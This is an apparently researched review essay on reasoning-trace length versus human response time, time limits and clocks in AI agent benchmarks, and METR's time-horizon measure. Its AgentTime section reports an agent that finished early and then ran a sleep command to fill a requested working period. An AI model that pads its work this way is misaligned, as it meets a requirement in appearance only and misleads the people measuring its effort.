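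Longer questions take people longer to read and may also lead models to write more. This alone can produce a correlation between human response time and the length of a model's reasoning. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested whether the correlation remains after adjusting for question length.

Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one of Arthur's problems, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver has to decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. Arthur gave 160 such problems to eight models and to 120 people, each of whom saw 40.

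Reading must have taken much of the human time. The problems averaged 33.5 words, which take about 8 seconds to read at 240 words per minute, and people spent at most 14 seconds per problem on average. The length of a problem correlated at 0.67 with the time people took. If length also correlated at 0.5 with a model's token count, we would expect a correlation of 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.33 between tokens and times even if difficulty had no effect on that count.

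After Arthur removed the effect of length, the correlations for the seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, and all were significant, so reading time doesn't explain the whole match. But DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model prompted to write out its steps, had a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.22), so it is unclear from this study how much reinforcement learning contributed.

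People and models also tended to fail on the same problems. People were right 82.5% of the time on problems that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. The second figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that some of the official answers were debatable. Long reasoning on such a problem may mean that the question is bad.

Davidson's study tests whether models' reasoning length matches people's response times when no answer is officially correct. Davidson asked 1,854 people to choose which of two invented social media posts more clearly broke a hate speech policy, and set the difficulty in advance through the slurs in each pair. The choice is easy when only one post contains a severe slur, and harder when both contain the same one, because the reader then has to weigh details such as the topic and the replies. On pairs with the same slur, people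 took 31% longer and six reasoning models used 51% to 306% more tokens.

The models' larger increases do not necessarily mean that they were more sensitive to difficulty than people were. If reading and clicking took up 60% of people's time and stayed constant, a 31% increase in their total time would correspond to a 78% increase in the time they spent deciding.

For individual decisions, the correlation between human times and token counts was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged by the combination of language in the two posts, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging removes differences between individual people and posts that are unrelated to the slurs. The length of a single trace is therefore poor evidence of how long a particular person would take, even when the category averages agree closely.

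The match between reasoning length and human response time doesn't extend to every task. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) used made-up Italian words. In one experiment, people saw a real word such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism) and chose which of two made-up words, *enfi* or *mavinchi*, seemed closer in meaning. In the other, they matched a made-up word to one of two real ones. Chen and colleagues compared people's response times with the token counts of DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini under two versions of the instructions. Only one of the eight correlations was significant, at 0.28 for o4-mini. If the eight tests were independent, there would be a 34% chance of at least one significant result even with no real relationship.

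Each correlation used only 50 problems. If the true value were 0.33, as for DeepSeek-R1 in Arthur's study, a test of that size would detect it about 65% of the time, so one failure to detect it would be weak evidence against a correlation. But DeepSeek-R1's four correlations were −0.10, 0.21, 0.02 and −0.05, which average 0.02. Its choices between made-up words also agreed with people's only about half the time, as random choices would. People apparently rely on fragments that remind them of real words, and the models may not detect these fragments because they divide words differently. If different problems are difficult for a model than for people, there is no reason to expect its token counts to match human response times.

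### Registering difficulty and allocating further work

Even where token counts match human times, people and models may behave very differently once a problem has proved hard. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, distinguishes whether a system registers difficulty (spends longer on harder problems) from how it allocates further work (when it persists and when it stops). For example, two students might both spend more time on the hardest exam questions, but one might give up early on the questions that seem hopeless while the other keeps working until time runs out.

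Wang reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data on three of the tasks and compared the length of successful and failed attempts. The simplest measure is the average log length of failed attempts minus that of successful ones, divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means failures are longer. But hard problems take longer and produce more failures, so this measure mixes difficulty with persistence.

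Suppose 100 people try an easy puzzle and 80 solve it, taking 60 seconds, while the other 20 give up after 50. Another 100 try a hard puzzle and 20 solve it, taking 120 seconds, while 80 give up after 100. Successes take longer than failures on both puzzles. Yet the average success takes 72 seconds and the average failure 90, because most of the failures are on the hard puzzle. Wang therefore also compared attempts at the same problem:

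| Task | People: failures minus successes (SD) | Models: failures minus successes (SD) | People: successes on the same problem | Models: successes on the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (ARC) | −0.10 | 1.47 to 3.13 | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive reasoning | 0.07 | 0.59 to 1.42 | 11% longer | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | −0.31 | 0.82 to 1.96 | 52% longer | 36% longer |

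The range for visual puzzles covers the four models with the most data. The percentages in the last two columns are converted from Wang's log-scale estimates.

On the visual puzzles, people who succeeded had spent longer than people who failed on the same puzzle, as expected from Goldhammer and colleagues' results on problem solving. The models showed the opposite pattern, with longer traces when they failed. Their trace length still reflected difficulty to some extent, since puzzles that took people longer also tended to take these models more tokens (rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30). That correlation alone would not have revealed that success went with longer times in people but shorter traces in models.

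Records of people's actions suggest that their failures are shorter because some people gave up early, though others worked hard and still failed. Among wrong attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. When Wang adjusted for the number of changes, the link between time and success weakened by about half. The failed model traces had more expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "actually", even compared with successful traces of the same length.

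The pattern was similar for intuitive reasoning, though the result for people was not significant on its own (p = 0.087). In relational reasoning, by contrast, successful attempts were longer than failures for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. The models' successes became shorter than their failures when Wang analysed the groups together, using only the problems they had in common. The joint analysis estimates how long each problem takes mainly from the much larger human sample, whereas the separate analysis of the models uses only their own data. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so there is little evidence for deciding between the two analyses.

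The comparisons on a single problem also don't show that a model would write more on its failed attempts than on its successful ones if it tried the same problem many times. Each model attempted each problem once, so a success and a failure on the same problem come from different models.

Wang offers an explanation based on the value of further work. A rational solver continues as long as:

expected improvement from one more step > cost of that step

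Suppose another minute would raise a person's chance of solving a puzzle by 2 percentage points, and the person values a solution at $1. Working for that minute is worth 2 cents, so a person who values their time at more than 2 cents a minute should stop. A model has no other use for the time. If its training rewards correct answers and doesn't penalize length, even a tiny expected improvement favors continuing. The model may also have learned to write at length even when this doesn't improve its answer, if the training happened to reward long answers.

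Wang proposes an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign runs of the same model on the same problem to different token limits and compare their accuracy. If accuracy kept rising with the limit, the long failures would be a drawback of a strategy that works overall. If accuracy levelled off while the traces kept growing, much of the extra reasoning would be waste.

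### Length as a sign of error

Reasoning models' longest traces deserve more suspicion than their shortest, whereas examiners are suspicious of people's fastest answers. Every model in Wang's analysis that allowed a comparison wrote more when it was wrong, on all three tasks. If the log lengths for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spreads, a difference of 1.47 standard deviations between their means gives a randomly chosen wrong answer an 85% chance of having a longer trace than a randomly chosen right one. A difference of 0.59 gives a 66% chance.

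This is useful for deciding which answers to check. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and that its wrong answers are one standard deviation longer on average. If a reviewer checks every answer longer than 90% of the right ones:

- the reviewer checks 39 of the 100 wrong answers
- the reviewer also checks 90 of the 900 right answers
- 39 of the 129 answers checked, or 30%, are wrong, compared with 10% of all the answers

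The reviewer finds errors three times as often as they would by checking answers at random, but misses 61 errors. Automatically rejecting long answers would be a mistake, since 70% of those over the threshold are right. Davidson suggests a similar use in content moderation, where a person could review the decisions with the longest traces.

Short traces are harder to interpret. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) point out in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* that when a developer shortens a model's reasoning, the shorter trace may show only that the model stopped sooner. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model found the answer more efficiently or that the question was easy.

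Averaging over repeated runs gives a steadier measure, because the same model can write traces of different lengths for the same question. When Arthur averaged trace lengths over 25 runs of gpt-oss-20b, their correlation with human response times rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Arthur also let the model choose its words more randomly in the repeated runs, which may account for some of the gain. The gain was smaller for two other models, and for DeepSeek-R1 it was not significant.

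Comparisons between models are the least reliable. If one model averages 400 tokens on a set of questions and another averages 976, the questions may be harder for the second, or the second may be a distilled model that writes 2.44 times as much about everything, or the same model at a higher effort setting. Comparing each trace with others from the same model, at the same setting and on questions of similar length, removes most of these differences. The evidence still comes mainly from open-weight models released in 2025, and none of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

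## Time limits and clocks in AI benchmarks

Many benchmarks stop an AI agent when it reaches a wall-clock time limit. Suppose an agent needs 40,000 tokens to solve a task. A server that generates 100 tokens per second takes 400 seconds, and one that generates 50 per second takes 800. With a 600-second limit, the same solution passes only on the faster server.

With a ten-minute limit, the slowest server that would pass generates about 67 tokens per second. If the agent also spends 150 seconds running tests, only 450 seconds remain for generation, and the minimum rises to 89. Commercial services differ in speed by more than this. In the earlier comparison of companies that serve gpt-oss-120b, the limit would cut off an average task on Amazon Bedrock but not on Cerebras. On a leaderboard that records only passes and failures, this would look like a difference in ability. Timed exams have the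 same problem of speededness, but a candidate's time doesn't depend on how busy a company's servers are.

### What happens when agents get more time

Terminal-Bench is a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, such as installing Windows 3.11. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the tasks to produce version 2.1, then studied the effect of the time limits. More than half of the failed attempts ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code harness to 18% with Google's Gemini CLI, although the harnesses also ran different models.

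To test whether agents that timed out would have succeeded with more time, Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limits to as much as 32 times the standard, which would turn 15 minutes into eight hours. They ran the same OpenAI models in two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and the benchmark's own Terminus-2. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex. With the extra time, that gap closed, and a 30-point gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points.

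Codex mainly helped GPT-5.4 finish sooner, but someone who saw only the standard scores might have concluded that it made the model much more capable. Both harnesses used OpenAI's own service, so serving speed probably explains little of the gap. The experiment can't show what caused the rest, since a slower harness may take more steps, wait longer for tools or lead the model to write more.

Many tasks stayed unsolved however much time the agents had. The share of tasks solved levelled off lower for the smaller open models (Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B) than for the others. Few attempts timed out at the largest time budget, except with the Qwen models, so most of the remaining failures were on tasks the agents could not solve as configured.

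Some of the original limits were too short even for the reference solutions. Buchanan and colleagues raised those limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and its tests needed. A known solution can now run in time, but an agent may still not have time to find one. If the reference solution and tests take 20 minutes, a 30-minute limit leaves an agent 10 minutes to work out what to do.

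The rule for handling timeouts also affects scores. Terminal-Bench grades whatever the agent has produced when time runs out, and 11.8% of these timed-out attempts pass. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested ten open models on data-science competitions with limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, and its rule was stricter. It counted any attempt that ran over as a timeout, even if a submission file already existed. An agent that saved a good answer early and kept trying to improve it until time ran out could therefore pass under Terminal-Bench's rule and fail under *TML-bench*'s.

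TML-bench's main scores are medians of five successful runs, so timeouts lower a model's success rate, which Pinchuk reports separately, but not its score. The agents also received different instructions at each time limit, so the improvement with longer limits doesn't come only from the extra time.

A limit matters less when few attempts reach it. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the errors in wrong answers to a set of very hard exam questions. According to these labels, the agent had exhausted its budget in 13.0% of the wrong attempts with one harness, OpenCode, and in none with another, ZeroClaw, so a larger budget could have corrected only a minority of the errors.

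### How a stated limit changes the work

Agents may also change how they work when they know the limit. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, studied this with 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, which normally have limits of 4 to 18 hours. They ran six models with limits from 1/128 of the normal time, less than four minutes for a typical task, up to the full time. All six scored higher with more time, but their order changed:

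- at limits up to 1/8 of the full time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points
- at 1/4, the two were level
- at the full limit, Fable 5.2 led by 54.6% to 44.2%

A leaderboard with a single limit would have shown only one of these results. The two OpenAI models used almost all the time allowed at every limit, while Fable 5.2 stopped after 82–88% of it and Claude Opus 5.5 after 60–75%. Each doubling of the limit added about 5 points for the OpenAI models, while for the Claude models it added about 2 points at the shortest limits and 10 at the longest.

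Cole and colleagues then told Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours for the same task. With the longer limit, it scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. None of the runs reached its limit, and most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. When told it had four hours, Opus often stopped work on the aircraft after about an hour. The medical licensing candidates in Harik's experiment seemed to respond to time pressure similarly, by hurrying from the start. GLM-5.3, by contrast, spent the same amount of time on the aircraft task and got the same score whether its stated limit was eight hours or sixteen.

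Re-scoring recorded runs as if the time limit had been shorter can underestimate the effect of a shorter limit. On aircraft design, 38 of Opus's 48 runs with an eight-hour limit finished within four hours. Re-scoring them with a four-hour limit would leave those 38 scores unchanged, so it would miss most of the drop in scores that occurred when Opus was told it had four hours.

*Late but Valuable* (2026) re-scored answers in this way to compare a model's fast and thinking modes at deadlines from 2.1 to 60 seconds. The prompt stated a 60-second deadline, and the paper warns that stating a different one might have changed the answers. Re-scoring is safer when the stated limit doesn't affect a model's answers, as was apparently the case with GLM-5.3.

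Giving the agent two attempts didn't make up for halving the length of each. On five of the tasks, Cole and colleagues compared one full-length run with two half-length runs, where the agent submitted whichever half-length run did better on the practice cases. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher on average.

### When acting in time is the task

For some tasks, a late answer is useless. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated smartphone environment where the clock keeps running while the model generates text. In one scenario, the agent has to message several colleagues, then order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes.

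GPT-5 at high effort had the best overall score on the benchmark, 42%, but scored 0.0% on the time-sensitive scenarios. When Froger and colleagues removed the generation latency, it scored 34.4%, so it could work out what to do in about a third of these scenarios, but not in time. Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7% with the same change, which put it behind GPT-5 instead of ahead.

Both sets of scores are useful. A user who needs the cab in three minutes should care about the score with latency, while a developer choosing a model to run on faster hardware should look at both. Gaia2 clearly meets one of the three conditions for scoring time, that the task needs speed. It less clearly meets the condition that the time comes from the ability being tested, because the time depends on the server as well as the model. Froger and colleagues adjust the clock for outages and rate limits, but a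 server that generates text slowly still slows the agent down.

Robots make the problem more visible. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboClock*, created 60 simulated tasks with time constraints, such as pressing an emergency stop within three seconds of a fault warning. They first paused the simulated world whenever the model was computing. Then they ran the tests again and counted the delay, by saving the state of the world, measuring how long the model took, and advancing the world by that time before carrying out the action. This keeps the speed of the simulation software out of the result. The table gives success rates on the easiest version of the tasks:

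| Model | World paused while the model computes | Measured latency included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.7% | 1.0% |
| π0.5, after training on 45 of the tasks | 10.3% | 8.3% |

Astra has the highest score with the world paused, but Gemini does much better than Astra when latency counts, partly because its successful attempts took a median of three turns, compared with six for Astra. π0.5, a robot-control system, responds much faster than the general-purpose models and so loses little to latency, but it failed every attempt at the 15 tasks it had not trained on. Slow computation isn't the main reason for the low scores, since all five models failed more than 80% of the time even with the world paused. People controlling the robot remotely succeeded 96% of the time.

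Zhao and colleagues then calculated Astra's delays from assumed generation speeds. Its success rate rose from 5.7% at 35 tokens per second to 18.0% at 3,000, with little further gain above about 1,000. A weaker model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, stayed near zero at every speed, so faster hardware helps only if the model can already do the task. The calculation counts only token generation time, which may be why Astra scored higher even at the slowest speed than the 3.0% measured through OpenAI's service.

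The measured differences between models also depend on hardware and serving conditions, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They ran the open models on eight A100 processors, while the commercial models' times depended on their companies' servers.

Pausing a simulated world while an agent computes can also make the agent look safer than it is. In *RT-Safe* (2026), agents move through a simulated environment with pedestrians. They completed over 90% of tasks both with pausing and in real time, but the share completed safely fell from 19.8% with pausing to 0.7% in real time. About 84% of the real-time collisions happened while the model was still computing, when pedestrians could walk into the stationary agent. The model with the fewest collisions was Inkling with pausing and Fable in real time. The real-time instructions encouraged shorter movements, so the clock was not the only difference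 between the conditions.

Even in real time, faster responses don't always lead to earlier actions. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) distinguishes response latency, the time from observing a game to producing a response, from action age, which also includes any wait before the action takes effect. If a game accepts actions every half-second, responses after 1.1 and 1.4 seconds both take effect at 1.5 seconds, so the difference in latency doesn't affect the outcome.

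### Simulated clocks

Researchers have tried several ways of keeping serving speed out of the score. One is to change how the benchmark counts time. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) expresses the choice as a formula:

time of action = time of observation + delay

The delay can be the model's measured latency, zero, or a time calculated from the number of tokens. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) instead counts each of the model's turns as 30 simulated seconds.

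Suppose an agent has to respond to an alarm within 40 seconds. It takes one turn and generates 3,000 tokens, and its server runs at either 100 or 50 tokens per second:

| Clock | Delay on the faster server | Delay on the slower server |
|---|---|---|
| Measured latency | 30 s, in time | 60 s, late |
| Paused during computation | 0 s, in time | 0 s, in time |
| Token clock, at 60 tokens per second | 50 s, late | 50 s, late |
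| 30 seconds per turn | 30 s, in time | 30 s, in time |

The last three clocks treat the two servers equally, but they don't agree on whether the agent was late.

If the clock is paused while a model thinks, a model that deliberates for an hour does as well as one that gives the same answer at once. This is a reasonable way to test whether an agent knows the rules of the road, but not whether it can drive. Comparing results under several clock settings helps to separate what an agent knows from whether it can act in time. *LiveCraft* (2026) runs the same game tasks in real time and with the world paused, and adds tests with the world slowed to half and quarter speed. If an agent's score improves as the world slows down, the agent was failing partly because it was too slow.

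A token clock penalizes long reasoning but ignores differences in generation speed. Small models often generate tokens faster than large ones on the same hardware, and a token clock removes that advantage. It also penalizes models that divide the same text into more tokens.

CoworkerBench simulates a working day in an office, with colleagues, emails and deadlines. Each turn takes 30 simulated seconds, however fast the model is. Barres and colleagues argue that a missed deadline is therefore a failure of ordering or judgment, not of speed. But the number of turns also depends on how the model and harness divide up the work. An agent that needs three turns to send three messages uses 60 more simulated seconds than one that can send them all in a single turn.

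The rule also means that reasoning within a turn does not advance the clock. Raising the models' reasoning effort reduced failures by 30% on checks that required an action. In Gaia2, the extra reasoning would have taken simulated time and could have made some of the actions late.

### Counting chances to act

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, suggest counting opportunities instead of seconds. Some controls on a computer screen are available only briefly, such as a link with a countdown. Suppose the agent gets R chances to look at the screen and act while the link is available, and takes the correct action on chance r. Its score, which they call critical-window slack, is:

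slack = (R − r + 1) / R

An agent that has five chances to click the link scores (5 − 2 + 1)/5 = 0.8 if it clicks on the second, 0.2 if it clicks on the fifth, and 0 if it misses the link.

The result doesn't depend on the hardware, but it shows only how promptly the agent acts relative to its chances to look. In a live system, an agent that takes 20 seconds per look would see a ten-second link at most once, but the benchmark would still give it five chances. The result therefore also depends on how often the designer lets the agent look. Dong and colleagues accept that counting chances can't replace measuring real delay, and they recommend reporting how often agents miss deadlines on stated hardware.

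### Deadline curves

Researchers can avoid choosing a single time limit by plotting the success rate against the deadline. *GenCoord* (2026) defines a point on such a curve as:

success by time t = attempts that succeed by time t / all attempts

Failed attempts stay in the denominator because an agent that solved a few easy tasks and failed the rest would look fast if researchers averaged only the times of its successful attempts. *AOS-Bench* (2026) counts a shorter total time as a gain only when success rates are comparable, because an agent can also finish sooner by leaving tasks undone.

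Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks:

| Deadline (minutes) | Agent A | Agent B | Agent B on a server twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 40 | 50% | 80% | 80% |

A is better with a 10-minute deadline and B with a 20-minute one. The last column assumes that B spends all its time generating and can solve at most 80% of the tasks. The faster server makes B better than A at 10 minutes too, but it doesn't change B's maximum. The level at which a curve flattens is therefore the best guide to what an agent can do, and how soon the agent reaches that level depends on the model, harness and server together.

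These curves are expensive because the deadlines have to be long enough for the results to level off. They may also be misleading if researchers build them from runs with a single stated limit, since an agent like Opus 5.5 would have worked differently under a different limit. For a benchmark of ability, a deadline curve with a generous final limit is still the most informative of these methods, provided that researchers run the agents separately for each limit and tell them what it is.

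### Token and cost budgets

A budget of 40,000 tokens would apply equally to the fast and slow servers in the opening example. It also wouldn't count waiting time, so an agent could run a six-hour simulation using only the few tokens needed to start it. Zhou and colleagues found that tokens and time can rank systems in opposite orders. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B used 24.6% fewer output tokens in the OpenCode harness than when it answered directly, but took 49.6% longer. For another model on a science test, the ZeroClaw harness increased token use but reduced the time taken. The times included tools and scheduling as well as generation.

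Dong and colleagues argue that token counts aren't comparable across models or providers, and recommend reporting the cost in dollars. OWE-Bench shows how much the choice matters:

| Model | Score | Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6% | 210.7 million | $105.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2% | 88.8 million | $234.63 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2% | more than Astra | $52.12 |

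Astra appears efficient under a token limit but expensive under a spending limit. The costs include model use but not the processors that some tasks required.

Cost per attempt can also mislead if many attempts fail, so Dong and colleagues suggest dividing the total cost by the number of verified successes. An agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per success, while one that costs $1.50 and succeeds 90% of the time costs $1.67. But prices reflect discounts and profit margins as well as computation, and they change, so a model's rank under a fixed cost budget could improve just because its developer cut the price.

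### Separate speed benchmarks

A benchmark can also measure speed as a result in its own right. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. It runs every agent on the same kind of virtual machine, starts the clock when the agent receives its instructions, and stops it when the agent finishes or reaches its limit. The measured time excludes setting up the machine and checking the result. The benchmark reports success, time and cost separately.

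On OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, Kimi K3 matched the success rate of GPT-6 Astra at high effort but took 4.4 times as long per task. Comparing only their success rates would have hidden this difference.

Less reasoning can also make an agent slower. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised the effort setting of Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium, it generated more than twice as many tokens per task, yet its average time fell from 492 to 268 seconds and its success rate rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. At low effort, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, and took 56 steps on average, compared with 32.5 at medium effort.

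Computer-use systems typically take two or three seconds to carry out an action and return a new screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues reduced this to 28 milliseconds or less, but some agents then took longer overall. The agents had learned to work with the usual delay, and the screenshot could now arrive before the computer had responded. An agent that had opened a "Save As" window, for example, might not see it and would have to wait and look again.

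Standard virtual machines don't remove every difference in infrastructure. Aggarwal and colleagues can use the same processors for all the open models they host themselves, but companies control the servers for models such as Astra. Their benchmark therefore measures how fast a service was when they tested it. This helps someone choosing a service, but the result may soon be out of date.

### Whether agents can manage their own time

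An agent with a time limit needs to know when to stop exploring and submit an answer. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents can control how long they work. It removed the time limits from 222 tasks drawn from 18 benchmarks and asked agents to work on each task for a specified period. Each agent did every task three times, with a different period each time, and the longest period was typically 16 times the shortest. All the agents could check a clock.

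| Agent | Finished within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18-fold | 12.1-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77-fold | 5.0-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86-fold | 1.9-fold |

Fable 5.1 usually ran over the shortest requested times and stopped before the longest. Its working time seemed to follow its own estimate of what the task needed, regardless of the request. The requested time affected its working time much more on open-ended tasks such as optimization, where there is always something left to improve. This may be why the newer Fable 5.2 used a steady share of its time on OWE-Bench, where every task is open-ended. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses of Astra and Fable, most of the difference between the two remained, so it came mainly from the models.

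An agent can meet a time requirement without using the time well. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish the task and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work, which may or may not have been worthwhile. In one case, Fable had an answer to a science question after about 20 seconds, then checked the clock repeatedly until the requested 75 seconds had passed.

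On nearly two-thirds of the tasks, agents got the same score when asked to work for the longest time as when asked to work for the shortest, and they improved on only about a quarter. But on one OSWorld task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. Stopping early is sensible only if the work is complete, so an agent also has to judge whether more work would help.

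Agents are not good at predicting how long they will take. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three models for a forecast before each task, each model's median forecast was 15 minutes. When no duration was requested, the median time they actually took was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. People, by contrast, more often underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

The models did better when asked how long a completed task had taken, if they could see timestamps and other clues in the record of their work. With those clues, Sol's typical error was 7%. Without them, its estimates were off by a factor of about 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's by about 2.6. An elapsed-time tool made the estimates almost exact.

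Such a tool would be easy to add to a benchmark with a wall-clock budget. An agent on a slow server could use it to see that time was running out and submit a simpler solution instead of being cut off. But the agents in the main experiment already had access to a clock, and Fable still finished on time in only 4% of its runs.

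## Human working time as a measure of task difficulty for AI

Evaluators can also time people to find out how hard a task is for a machine. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this to produce a widely cited measure of AI progress called the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

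### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using about 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out a type of file by its name. One of the longest, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of 1, 2 and 4 hours give ∛(1 × 2 × 4) = 2 hours.

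AI agents then attempt each task about eight times, and the researchers fit a logistic curve for each agent:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(horizon / human time)))

This resembles the item response models used for exams, except that the logarithm of human time takes the place of difficulty. The slope, β, measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent's results look like this:

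| Human time | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

A curve with β = 0.6 fits these results and crosses 50% success at one hour, which is the agent's time horizon. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 0.55. The curve crosses 80% at 12 minutes, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% one. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio for real models.

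The calculation doesn't include the time the agent takes. An agent with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in ten minutes or run for many hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps.

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, not its chance of success on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

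### The latest estimates

In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Within a year, the best models were approaching the limits of the test. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66 hours). That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or two years of progress at the rate reported in the 2025 paper. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

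On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, and METR acknowledges in the update's full title that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

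The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. A sample of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon, so the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays much the same.

### What human time contains besides difficulty

Familiarity with the code makes the largest measured difference to how long people take. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A repair that takes a maintainer 10 minutes could count as a task of 50 minutes to three hours. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer.

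Incentives also affect how long people take. Someone paid only by the hour has a reason to work slowly. METR asked people to work as quickly as possible and paid extra for speed or success, but a contractor hoping for a speed bonus may skip a check that an employee would make, much as an exam candidate becomes less cautious when the penalty for errors is small.

Other influences on working time depend on the length of the task. Reading 480 words of instructions at 240 words per minute takes two minutes, which is half of a four-minute task but less than 1% of a four-hour one. Typing can take up much of a long programming task without making it harder for an AI system that generates the whole program at once. A one-hour lunch break adds 14% to a seven-hour task if it is counted as working time, but a ten-minute task would not include one.

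The average excludes people who fail. In the two sets of longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Suppose five people try a task, three finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours, and two give up. METR's method gives the task a length of 2 hours, the geometric mean of the three successful times. If the other two people would have needed 16 hours each, the geometric mean for all five would be 4.6 hours.

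ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. This correction requires assumptions about people who never finished. An attempt abandoned after an hour because the pay was poor gives little information about the task's difficulty.

### Errors that shift the level and errors that change the trend

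Suppose one model has a horizon of 1 hour and another, released a year later, has a horizon of 4 hours. The table shows what happens if the recorded human times are wrong:

| Correct human times | Earlier model | Later model | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 1 hour | 4 hours | 6 months |
| Twice as long for every task | 2 hours | 8 hours | 6 months |
| 1 hour is right, but "4 hours" should be 8 | 1 hour | 8 hours | 4 months |
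| 1 hour is right, but "4 hours" should be 2 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 12 months |

If every human working time were doubled, both horizons would double and the growth rate would not change. An error that varies with task length would also change the growth rate, and it is hardest to rule out for long tasks because fewer people have completed them.

METR encountered this kind of error when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The benchmark's human times were estimates for engineers who already knew the code, and they were especially far below the times of METR's contractors on the easiest tasks. This made the weaker models' horizons too short and progress look faster, although it may not explain the whole difference.

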